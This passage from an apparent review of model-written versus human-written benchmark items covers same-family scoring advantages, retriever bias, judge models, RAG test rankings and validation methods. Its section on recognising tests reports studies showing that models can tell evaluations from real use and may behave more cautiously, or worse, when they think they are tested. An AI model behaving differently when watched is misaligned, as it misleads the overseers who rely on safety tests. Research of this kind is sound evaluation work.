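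*OenoBench* (2026), a test of wine knowledge, shows that such figures can mislead. Google's models scored 6 to 10 points lower on Google-written questions than on the rest, because those questions were harder for every model. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on Anthropic-written questions. This is better evidence of an advantage, because those questions were easier only for Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models showed no clear difference.

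Other results also vary in direction. *BenchBench* (2026) found that most model families scored slightly higher on items written by their own family, but Claude and Qwen3 scored lower. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand the rules for choosing compatible software versions, found no significant advantage for any model, and Gemini did worse on its own items. But it had only 60 own-family items per model, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

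An average near zero can hide large differences for individual models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), where models use live software tools, models scored on average within 0.5 points of each other on tasks written by their own family and tasks written by others. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. Leaving out its own family's tasks lowers its overall score from 50.3% to the level of the third-placed model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower on its own family's tasks than on the rest. Some of these gaps may reflect task difficulty, but a benchmark built only from GLM's tasks would have given a very different impression of both models.

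Two studies more carefully separate an advantage on text written by a model of the same family from general ability. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the writer's family scored 5.9 points higher overall, but their lead was no larger on the model-written tasks, so they were apparently just stronger models. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used 560 questions from each of three writer models and adjusted statistically for question difficulty and solver strength. It found no significant advantage for any family, and the solvers ranked in almost the same order whichever model had written the questions.

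Some models therefore seem to do better on particular tasks when a model from their own family wrote the specification, but this advantage doesn't seem consistent across recent families. It is still a good reason for benchmark builders to use several models to write specifications.

### A learned preference in search

Neural retrievers are models that score how well documents match a search query. Researchers noticed that popular retrievers often ranked model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argued that this happens because retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict.

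Later work suggests that the preference comes largely from training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested a retriever called Contriever on a collection that contained a human-written and a model-written version of each scientific passage. Before training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with examples of relevant passages, Contriever's score for its top result was 27.7 for human-written passages and 22.7 for model-written ones. After training, the scores were 24.0 and 31.0. Results for other retrievers without this training varied, and some favoured human-written text in one collection and model-written text in another.

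Huang and colleagues found a similar change in three retrievers and offered an explanation. The passages that people had marked as relevant in MS MARCO had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection. Model-written passages also have lower perplexity, so a retriever that learns to associate the style of relevant passages with relevance will also favour model-written text. This is a shortcut, because the style does not indicate whether a passage answers a particular query.

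Perplexity is only a small part of that style. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was between −0.02 and −0.03. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity using the retrievers' own internal representations and found that its agreement with relevance was close to chance.

A solver that receives one specification doesn't have to choose between documents, so this preference can't raise its score in the same way. The preference is more relevant to retrieval benchmarks. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) describes a library benchmark made entirely of model-written documents and acknowledges that the preference may affect its rankings by an unknown amount.

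### When models grade student work

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example of models doing worse with human material. They collected 224 high-school students' solutions to 14 mathematics problems. Models of varying ability then wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems while role-playing as students. Experts graded both sets, and four judge models tried to match the experts' scores.

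| Judge model | Exact match, model-written | Exact match, student | Wrong by 2 or more points, model-written | Wrong by 2 or more points, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Humans could grade the student solutions fairly consistently. On a sample of 50, a second human grader matched the original score 82% of the time and never differed from it by 2 points or more.

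Mao and colleagues also measured how predictable the mistakes were. At each step of a faulty solution, they recorded the highest probability a model gave to any token in the writer's next step, then took the largest of these values for the whole passage. This value averaged 0.33 for model-written mistakes and 0.11 for student mistakes. Models from two other families also gave higher values for model-written mistakes.

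The difference seems to lie more in the reasoning than in the wording. The researchers took 72 student solutions that a judge had graded badly and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the logic. The judge was still wrong by at least 2 points on 89% of them. The small improvement may be partly luck, since the solutions were chosen because the judge had failed on them. In a related test, rewriting the students' steps lowered their average predictability from 0.11 to 0.06.

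The gap could have other explanations. The two sets contained different mistakes, and some may be harder for any grader to assess. Software also transcribed the students' handwriting, although the researchers checked for errors.

RealMath-Eval bears on coding benchmarks only by analogy, because a judge has to follow a student's reasoning in a solution, while a coding model has to work out what a user wants from a specification. But RealSWE and RealMath-Eval both suggest that changing the style of human text has little effect when the ideas stay the same. In a specification, the equivalent of a student's unexpected reasoning might be a user's mistaken belief about the fault, which a change of tone wouldn't add.

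### Recognising a test

Predictable or unnatural text might also help a model detect that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations and tasks. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional evaluations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

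These results don't show that models recognise tests by their model-written text. The OpenAI study included SWE-bench, which uses human-written GitHub issues, and GPT-5.2 recognised every SWE-bench run as a test. Its reasoning mostly referred to obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* tests the text itself more directly. It uses Petri, a tool in which one model plays a user to test another. A judge model compared pairs of opening messages, one from Petri and one from a real user, and picked the one more likely to be real. It chose Petri's message 23% of the time. When Petri could use a model that imitates real users' messages, this rose to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

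However, whole conversations became no more convincing. The judge often cited an unusually neat storyline or a scenario that seemed designed to test harmful behaviour. The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* found that the same judge model's choices could shift by 30 to 43 points depending on which conversation came first.

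A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most in safety evaluations. Anthropic warns that a model may act more cautiously during a test than in real use, which would make it look safer than it is. A model could also behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

Making a test more realistic doesn't always change the result. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to test whether a model cheats on coding tasks. A judge mistook the conversations for real ones 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. The tests were still fairly easy to recognise, so a larger improvement in realism might have had more effect.

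## Effects on scores and model rankings

Coding experiments provide little direct evidence on whether model-written specifications change how solvers rank. The near-equal success rates in the SWE-smith comparison came from a single solver. Kim and colleagues found rank changes when requests were shortened, and the rank changes in ComplexCodeEval came from docstrings that narrated the code. There are cleaner comparisons in question answering, where several solvers attempted both human-written and model-written versions of a test.

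### Two reading tests rewritten by a model

Gill and colleagues asked whether a model could replace the people who wrote CondaQA and DROP, two reading-comprehension tests based on Wikipedia passages. DROP questions require steps such as counting, sorting or subtracting. CondaQA questions are about the consequences of something the passage negates. In one passage, a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards.

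Each CondaQA question comes with the original passage and three edited versions. One edit rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. For example, adding a guitar to a passage's list of destroyed possessions changes the answer to one question from yes to no. A second score, consistency, is the share of questions a solver answers correctly with every version of the passage.

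GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, wrote the new questions and edits. The researchers developed the process by trial and error:

1. They gave the model prompts based on the instructions for the original human writers. Few of the resulting questions followed the guidelines.
2. They wrote new prompts from scratch. For CondaQA, the model had to find what the passage negated, reverse it, consider what would follow, and only then write a question. In samples of 16, this produced valid questions 37.5% of the time for CondaQA and 25% for DROP.
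3. They had the model write eight questions per passage and check each one in a series of separate requests. The CondaQA checks rejected questions about facts stated in the passage and questions that repeated the negation. The DROP checks rejected questions that needed only one part of the passage, combined several questions, or relied on outside knowledge such as the rules of a sport. The first question to pass every check went into the dataset.
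4. One researcher read 16 results after each promising change, and at least 100 at the end.

In the final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. All 16 questions in the last small DROP sample had been valid, so the small samples overstated validity.

Sixteen language researchers then compared human-written and model-written items and chose the one that better followed the guidelines. They chose the model-written item more often in five of six categories. The exception was a type of DROP edit that adds a reasoning step. For the questions themselves, the model's lead was small, at 35.5% against 32.3% for CondaQA and 25.0% against 18.8% for DROP, with the rest tied. When Gill and colleagues counted only the model-written questions that both the rater and one of the authors considered valid, the lead grew to 53.3% against 20.0% for CondaQA and 31.8%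 against 4.5% for DROP. But this comparison favours the model because it excludes invalid model-written questions without also excluding invalid human-written ones.

For the final test, the researchers kept only valid model-written questions for which at least two of three people agreed on the answer. This left 59 CondaQA questions and 66 DROP questions. Five solvers attempted these and the human-written versions. The CondaQA figures below are accuracy, and the DROP figures give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

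| Solver | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

Every solver scored higher on the model-written questions, by an average of 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 on DROP. Llama gained only 0.4 points on CondaQA, and its consistency across all four passages fell from 51.2% to 36.4%, which moved it from first place to last on that measure.

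The expert raters, who had the guidelines in front of them, often preferred the items that proved easier. Gill and colleagues suggest that the model's items were simpler and followed the rules more closely, while people interpreted the rules in their own ways and sometimes embellished their items. A rater comparing the two may mark the human item down for the same irregularity that makes it hard to solve.

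However, the size of the DROP gap is doubtful. The human-written sample came from questions that other researchers had chosen to edit, and it was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the model-written questions. On a larger set of human-written questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, which would reduce their gaps to 6.6 and 3.7 points. These larger sets use different passages, so they can't replace the original comparison, but they suggest a gap of 20 points is too high. The CondaQA sample isn't unusually hard in this way, since o3-mini and Llama scored about the same on it as on the full set.

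### What five solvers can establish

The CondaQA scores produce two very different rankings. GPT-4o is last on the human-written questions and first on the model-written ones, which reverses its order with all four other solvers. o3-mini also overtakes Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. That makes six discordant pairs out of ten. The four concordant pairs are Llama ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, and Llama, GPT-4 Turbo and o3-mini each ahead of Qwen. Kendall's tau is therefore

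τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2

On DROP, the five solvers finish in exactly the same order on both versions, so τ = 1.

Gill and colleagues conclude from CondaQA that model-written tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. The evidence is weak. Each of the 59 questions in the model-written version is worth 1.7 points, and the top four solvers on that version score within 4.4 points of each other. If the human-written set was about the same size, the 95% margin of error on o3-mini's 10.7-point rise is about ±15 points. Leaving out GPT-4o alone would raise τ from −0.2 to 0.33.

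The result is still a warning, because a benchmark builder looking at the CondaQA questions would have had no reason to expect it. They had gone through the same kind of process as the DROP questions, and raters liked them about as much as the human-written ones. A same-family advantage doesn't obviously explain the result either. The three OpenAI solvers gained more than the other two on CondaQA (9.3 points against 3.0), but not on DROP (20.7 against 21.0).

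### How filtering can remove difficulty

Gill and colleagues say their own prompts and checks may have made the questions easier. A writer model that has to approve a question is more likely to approve one it can follow. Checking that human answerers agree could have a similar effect, since people disagree more about hard questions.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A builder has 200 items, of which 100 are clear and 100 are vague. A solver gets 90% of the clear items right and 40% of the vague ones, so its expected score is 65%. To weed out faulty items, the builder runs a similar model once on each item and keeps those it solves. That leaves about 90 clear items and 40 vague ones. If the solver now attempts these 130 items, its expected score is

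(90 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4) / 130 = 97/130 ≈ 75%

The solver hasn't improved and no item has changed. The filter has raised the score by 10 points by changing the mix of items.

This calculation assumes that attempts at vague items are independent, which favors the builder. The solver will probably succeed on many of the same vague items as the similar model. If it always solves the 40 that survived, the expected score becomes (81 + 40)/130, or 93%.

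The filter can also reverse a ranking, because removing most of the vague items reduces the advantage of a solver that is better at them. Suppose a second solver gets 80% of the clear items right and 60% of the vague ones. On the full set, it leads the first solver by 70% to 65%. On the filtered set, under the original assumption, it scores (72 + 24)/130, or 73.8%, just below the first solver's 74.6%.

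An item can be hard only because its answer key is wrong or it has no single answer, and that kind of difficulty is worth removing. In *BenchBench*, six models wrote tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Automated checks rejected about 11% of the 16,669 items. When a writer model had more items rejected, its remaining items also tended to be worse at separating strong solvers from weak ones (correlation −0.62). With only six writer models this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that faulty items add noise to a ranking. The tests also varied sharply between subjects in how well they reproduced a reference ranking of the solvers.

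Benchmark builders therefore have to remove faulty items without removing hard ones. A model's failure to solve an item is weak evidence of a fault, since models are also likely to fail good, difficult items.

### Questions written from a single passage

Many companies use systems that answer questions from staff or customers using internal documents. A retriever finds passages that seem relevant, and a language model writes an answer based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether such systems rank in the same order on model-written questions as on human-written ones.

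The researchers used four collections of documents. SQuAD and ASQA are public benchmarks based on Wikipedia. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, contain internal documents from the software company Pega, real questions people had asked its chatbots, and answers corrected by the researchers' colleagues. Each collection had between 94 and 100 human-written questions. GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each, working from one document at a time, and the researchers did not filter them.

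In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and only the retrieval settings varied. Three systems passed it at most one, five or ten passages, and the fourth passed it ten regardless of how weakly they matched the question. The systems ranked mostly the same on human-written and model-written questions. Average τ was 0.84 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.67 on two other measures of similarity to the reference. Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67.

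The second experiment kept the retrieval settings fixed and varied the answering model among GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. This time, the two sets of questions often produced different model rankings, and τ was close to zero or negative for several combinations of collection and measure.

The first comparison was probably easier to get right, because almost any set of questions is likely to expose the disadvantage of a system that receives one passage against one that receives ten. Answering models differ in subtler ways, including how they phrase an answer and how they handle a vague question. Van Elburg and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o's style may have favoured GPT-4o as a solver. Resemblance to its reference answers can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on two measures that don't use a reference answer.

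These answering models are now old, and the researchers didn't test for statistical significance because there were so few systems. They also deliberately used a simple method to generate questions, so a more careful one might do better.

#### Why retrieval becomes easy

Even in the first experiment, model-written and human-written questions produced different rankings on one measure, Context Precision, which checks whether the retriever puts the relevant passages near the top of its list. On this measure, τ averaged only 0.08. All four systems scored highly on the model-written questions, but on most of the human-written sets, the system limited to one passage did clearly worse than the others.

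The way the model wrote the questions explains this well. Suppose, to invent an example, that a writer model receives the page on rail travel from a company's expenses handbook. It might ask:

> What is the deadline for submitting rail receipts under the domestic travel policy?

The question repeats the page's own distinctive terms. A retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so it will probably put that page first. The page also contains the whole answer, because the writer model had nothing else to draw on. An employee might ask instead:

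> can I still claim for the Leeds trip? it got cancelled

The answer may depend on the deadline, the rules on cancelled bookings and who approves exceptions. These may be on three different pages, none of which mentions Leeds. A retriever that returns only its best match would do well on the first question and badly on the second.

The real examples differ in a similar way. In the ASQA collection, a question generated by GPT-4o asks which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. A human-written question asks how many state parks Virginia has, and its reference answer has to give figures for both 1936 and 2016 because the question doesn't mention a date.

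Human-written questions can also be narrow. Those in SQuAD are very specific, and their answers are short phrases copied from the text. Much of this narrowness therefore comes from writing questions to fit a passage, whereas a real user starts with a problem and doesn't know which document will help. A model that writes a task specification after seeing the finished bug fix has the same kind of hindsight.

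### Where rankings held up

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports the most favourable results. Majurski and Matuszek took passages from 12 question-answering datasets with human-written questions. A writer model identified the topics in each passage and wrote one difficult question per topic, with an answer and an explanation. Thirteen models then attempted both sets of questions.

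The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which uses the distance d that each model moves between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

It has the same range as Kendall's tau. They also report Pearson's correlation between the scores themselves. These are results for some of the writer models.

| Writer of the questions | Rank agreement, multiple choice | Rank agreement, open-ended | Score correlation, multiple choice |
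|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of five models | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

With 13 models, a ρ of 0.91 corresponds to a model's rank typically shifting by about 1.6 places, which is good agreement for a test that needs no human question writers. For open-ended questions, the typical shift was about 3.3 places, which is a lot among 13 models. The question format clearly affected rank agreement, although Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings don't depend on it.

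Scores also depended on which model wrote the questions, and a capable model didn't always write good ones. GPT-4.1 mini's questions were so easy that every solver scored close to 100%. They tended to be very long, and the researchers suspect that the extra detail pointed solvers towards the answer. In CondaQA, by contrast, the easier model-written questions were shorter, averaging 18 words against 27 for the human-written ones. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which probably depends on whether the extra words help to locate the answer or add something to work out.

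Two features of the experiment may have made agreement more likely. First, Llama 4 Maverick reworded nearly all the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and added wrong options for the multiple-choice version. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question that named the Super Bowl, the stadium and the city. This removed some of the vagueness that distinguishes human questions. Results were almost the same when two other models did the rewording, but that doesn't show what would have happened with the original wording. Second, the solvers ranged from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to o4-mini, and solvers that differ so much are easy to rank.

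In a second test, which avoided the rewording, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b write questions from open textbooks in six subjects. They compared the results with the matching parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder, human-curated test of academic knowledge. Rank agreement was 0.83 and the score correlation was 0.78, even though nobody had matched individual questions by topic. The researchers read 120 of the new questions and found that 111 were well formed and had correct answers. They don't yet consider the method suitable for the strongest models.

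A high Pearson correlation means that scores on the model-written and human-written questions rise and fall together, but the model-written questions could still overstate every solver's score. If every solver scored exactly 15 points higher on the model-written questions, the correlation would be 1.

#### A test with library documents

Bommarito tested the same idea differently in 2026 with SHELF, where models wrote the documents instead of the questions. A writer model received a subject, genre, audience and other details, and wrote a document to match. The solvers, 24 embedding models, then had to assign the document to one of 21 broad Library of Congress subjects. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers that a simple classifier can use.

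For comparison, the same solvers classified 3,016 human-written passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, and 4,924 human-written catalogue records from LCSHBench.

| Collections compared | Spearman's ρ (95% interval) | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.870 (0.61–0.98) | 0.761 | 12% |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.765 (0.43–0.96) | 0.645 | 18% |
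| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 (0.86–0.99) | 0.841 | 8% |

The last row shows that even two human-written collections don't produce identical rankings, so some of the disagreement with SHELF would probably have occurred whoever wrote the documents. The model-written collection agreed less with both than they did with each other, but the intervals are too wide to confirm a difference. The table also shows that Spearman's ρ is higher than Kendall's τ for the same rankings, so the 0.91 that Majurski and Matuszek report wouldn't necessarily meet a threshold of 0.9 for τ.

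Agreement held for three other tasks based on the same subjects: retrieving documents, grouping them, and judging whether two shared a subject. Bommarito set the criterion for success before running these three tasks. Agreement also held when three weak solvers were removed, though the lowest correlation fell to 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93.

Scores, however, differed between the collections. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained and tested within each collection, scored 0.88 on SHELF, 0.51 on Gutenberg and 0.56 on LCSHBench, where 1 is perfect. One cause was leakage, as 19.1% of the SHELF documents named their own subject in their first 200 words, compared with 6.1% of the Gutenberg passages. Deleting label words from each document lowered the solvers' average score by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, while deleting the same number of random words made almost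 no difference. The order of the solvers barely changed (ρ = 0.987), so the label words had helped nearly all of them by similar amounts. Most of the gap between the collections remained, and its cause is unclear.

Rank correlations based on a small group of solvers can be misleading. In a separate comparison of two tasks within SHELF, the rank correlation was 0.450 for the first nine models to finish and 0.815 for all 24. The five solvers in the CondaQA comparison could have been similarly unrepresentative.

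SHELF differs considerably from coding benchmarks because its solvers are small embedding models that classify the model-written text rather than carry it out as a request. It supports the general idea that rankings can stay the same when scores change, but provides little evidence about whether tidy bug reports would preserve a ranking of coding agents.

### When a shift in scores changes the order

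Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, summarise the logic of drawing conclusions from benchmarks as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Any inference from benchmark scores depends on assumptions. If the items are a random sample from some source and did not influence the models being tested, the scores can be used to estimate how the models would perform on other items from that source. For a model-written benchmark, the source is a particular writer model with a particular prompt and set of filters. Predicting scores on human-written items requires a further assumption about how those items relate to the model-written ones.

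The simplest such assumption is that every solver gains the same amount. Something close to this happened in image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, then the field's main benchmark. In one version of the new test, each of the 13 best classifiers lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a more extreme case in which researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on noisy web images, and the designs ranked in the same order as before.

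A ranking can also stay the same when some solvers gain more than others. Suppose model-written items halve every solver's error rate. Two solvers that score 60% and 70% on human-written items would then score 80% and 85% on model-written ones. The weaker solver gains 20 points and the stronger one 15, but their order does not change. The ranking is the same whenever a higher score on one version always means a higher score on the other.

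But the lead has shrunk from 10 points to 5, so chance is more likely to reverse it. If there are 200 items and the solvers' results are treated as independent, the lead falls from 2.1 standard errors to 1.3. The builder would need about two and a half times as many of the easier items to separate the two solvers as reliably as before. When all the scores are near 100%, as with GPT-4.1 mini's questions, the ranking may be mostly noise.

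The order changes for a more substantial reason when the new items require a different mix of abilities and some solvers gain more than others. On the human-written CondaQA questions, Llama led GPT-4o by 11.2 points. GPT-4o gained 13.9 points more than Llama on the model-written version and finished 2.7 points ahead. On DROP, o3-mini started 12.6 points ahead of GPT-4o and kept its lead because GPT-4o's gain was only 6.5 points larger. A much smaller difference in gains can reverse the order of solvers that start within a point of each other, like those that changed places in RealSWE.

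Language models may be more prone to such swaps than the image classifiers were, because each developer uses different training data. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that rankings from different benchmarks agree better when every model first trains on the kind of task being tested. It speculates that some of the original disagreement came from differences in how much the models had already trained on such tasks. If so, a writer model that favours exam-style questions could help any solver trained heavily on exams, whatever its model family.

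## Checking for the gap and correcting for it

A benchmark builder can check whether a model-written specification describes the code accurately, whether it resembles what people write, and whether solvers get the same results with it as with a human-written one. The first two checks take less work because they don't need two versions of every task, but only the third measures the score gap.

### Testing a description by running the code

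A specification can be wrong because the writer model misread the code. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) measured how often this happened when three models wrote comments for 180 Java methods. At least half of the comments by StarCoder, an open model, contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, so the study is now mainly useful for its method.

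The researchers first tried nine existing ways to detect the errors in GPT-3's comments. These included asking GPT-3 whether the comment matched the code and measuring how closely it resembled the developers' own comment. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. They then developed "document testing":

1. A model receives the comment and the method's signature, along with some help in setting up tests, but not the code inside the method.
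2. It turns the comment into testable statements of the form "when this happens, the method does that".
3. It writes three tests for each statement.
4. Software runs the tests on the real code. Failures suggest that the comment is wrong.

For example, according to one comment, a method would return nothing if given an unknown column name. The test failed because the method raised an error instead.

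A test can also fail because the model wrote it badly. Kang and colleagues measured how well the test results separated accurate comments from inaccurate ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment gets a better score than a randomly chosen inaccurate one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their best AUC was 0.67. One cut-off would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments, but also 28% of the accurate ones.

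*CASCADE* (2026) reduces such false alarms by also having a model write new code from the documentation. It reports a fault only if the existing code fails a test that the new code passes. If both fail, the test may be wrong.

To check a bug report in this way, a builder would run the generated tests on the repaired program. A pass would mean that the report's testable statements are true of the repair, but not that the report is complete. A vague report such as "monthly totals are broken again" could pass because it contains almost nothing to test, and a report that gives away the whole fix would pass too. Running the code also can't show what the developers intended. According to one model-written comment in Kang and colleagues' study, a method accepted every compression format on a list, but the developers supported only some of them.

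If a model rewrote an existing description, people can compare the two versions. For *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), three annotators read a sample of 480 rewritten computing problems alongside the originals. They marked a rewrite as unfaithful if it changed the task for even one possible input, for example by altering a numerical limit or tie-breaking rule, or if they were unsure. The researchers removed the 20 problems that a majority had marked. A check like this could catch an invented detail such as the 10,000 users in GPT-4's rewrite of the university website requirement. But the annotators judged the meaning without solving the problems, so they couldn't tell whether a faithful rewrite was easier.

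### Rebuilding the code from the description

Regeneration tests whether a description is complete. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, had a model describe a source file without seeing its tests. A model that couldn't see the original file then wrote a new one from the description and a list of the names that other parts of the program needed. Finally, software ran the original tests on the new file.

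The researchers tried this on 11 files from SymPy, and the rebuilt code passed an average of 32% of the tests. One file passed every test in all three runs, and four never passed any. Some descriptions left out exact output text or an import (an instruction to load other code) that the file needed.

A high score means the description contains nearly everything a model needs to reproduce the tested behaviour, which is useful in documentation but can be a fault in a benchmark. The docstring that narrated jsoup's code step by step would probably score well, because it leaves the model little to work out. In Arman and Molybog's results, descriptions that were longer relative to the code also tended to score higher (correlation 0.88). A builder who chose specifications by this score could therefore favour descriptions that leak the solution.

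The score also depends on the model that rebuilds the code. Two open-weight models scored zero on every file because they invented imports, an error unrelated to the quality of the descriptions. If a benchmark builder keeps only the descriptions that a model can turn back into working code, the benchmark will favour tasks that models already handle well. For a bug report, regenerating the fix means attempting the task, so this is another filter that removes hard tasks along with faulty ones.

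A description that works well for regeneration may not help a solver with ordinary work. Arman and Molybog used the regeneration score to improve the prompt for writing descriptions. When the solver couldn't see the source file, it passed an average of 8% of the tests with the issue alone and 71% with the issue plus a description from the improved prompt. When solvers could read the code, as coding agents normally can, neither short nor full descriptions clearly helped. In the largest of these comparisons, Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 33 of 58 tasks with the issue alone and 29 with a short description added.

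### Comparing text statistics

The simplest way to check whether model-written specifications resemble human-written ones is to measure the same features in both, such as sentence length or the share of bug reports that state the desired behaviour. Averages aren't enough, because a set of medium-length reports could have the same average length as a mixture of one-word requests and pasted error logs. The comparison also needs a measure of how much two human-written samples differ from each other.

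*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones. The researchers took 5,000 real conversations about coding and gave each user's goal to 24 models, which played the user in new conversations. Another model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests and responded to answers. Software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and the researchers compared the shares of real and simulated users in each group.

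Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of shares differ, and is zero when they are identical. Two samples of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028. The closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246 from real users, nearly nine times as much. The furthest simulator had a divergence of 0.608.

The result of the check depends on which features are compared. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations instead, all the simulators seemed close to real users, which they attribute to overlapping words and subject matter. A pass therefore shows only that the measured features match. Model-written bug reports could match the sentence lengths of real ones exactly and still differ from them by always stating the desired behaviour.

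A simple baseline can also help interpret a resemblance score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a workplace questionnaire as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. On a combined measure of resemblance, the best model scored 0.81, a statistical method that used no language model scored 0.82, and the same employees' real answers scored 0.89.

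### Training a classifier

A builder who doesn't know which features to measure can mix equal numbers of human-written and model-written texts, train a classifier to tell them apart, and test it on texts it hasn't seen. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no usable difference.

Classifiers can find differences that people barely notice. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on real technical support chats from a telecommunications company. A classifier distinguished the best model's conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy. But 16 volunteers who compared conversations without knowing their source rated that model's conversations almost as realistic as the real ones.

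High accuracy isn't necessarily a serious problem, since the classifier may have found a pattern that doesn't affect a solver, such as the template headings and old version numbers that GitHub issues often contain. Zerhoudi (2026) recommends two controls in *SimEval-IR*, a toolkit for evaluating simulated search users. One is to train a classifier only on which data fields are present, to find out whether formatting reveals the source. The other is to shuffle the labels, after which accuracy should fall to chance.

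Low classifier accuracy can also be misleading, because the classifier may be too weak or the texts too short. In Veyret and colleagues' tests on single messages, the classifier was least accurate on messages from Gemma 3 270M, at 63.6%. But a judge model gave those messages the lowest marks for preserving what the real customer was trying to say. A specification can likewise be hard to identify as model-written and still state the wrong requirements.

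### Asking people to judge

In a blind rating study, people compare specifications or guess who wrote them without being told the source. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used one to evaluate instructions for writing news articles. Each instruction had a main task and 39 constraints.

The usual way to generate such constraints is similar to writing a bug report from a finished fix. A writer model reads a real article and lists constraints that the article satisfies. These constraints can be oddly specific, such as "Begin by describing high schoolers walking out of class across Alaska". Sharma and colleagues instead showed the model two similar articles and asked for constraints that both satisfied. The Alaska constraint became "Begin with a scene that involves students participating in a protest".

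Two experts with master's degrees in computer science compared the model-written constraints with ones written by crowd workers. For each pair, they chose the more natural set or called it a tie. Each expert made 100 comparisons, and they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

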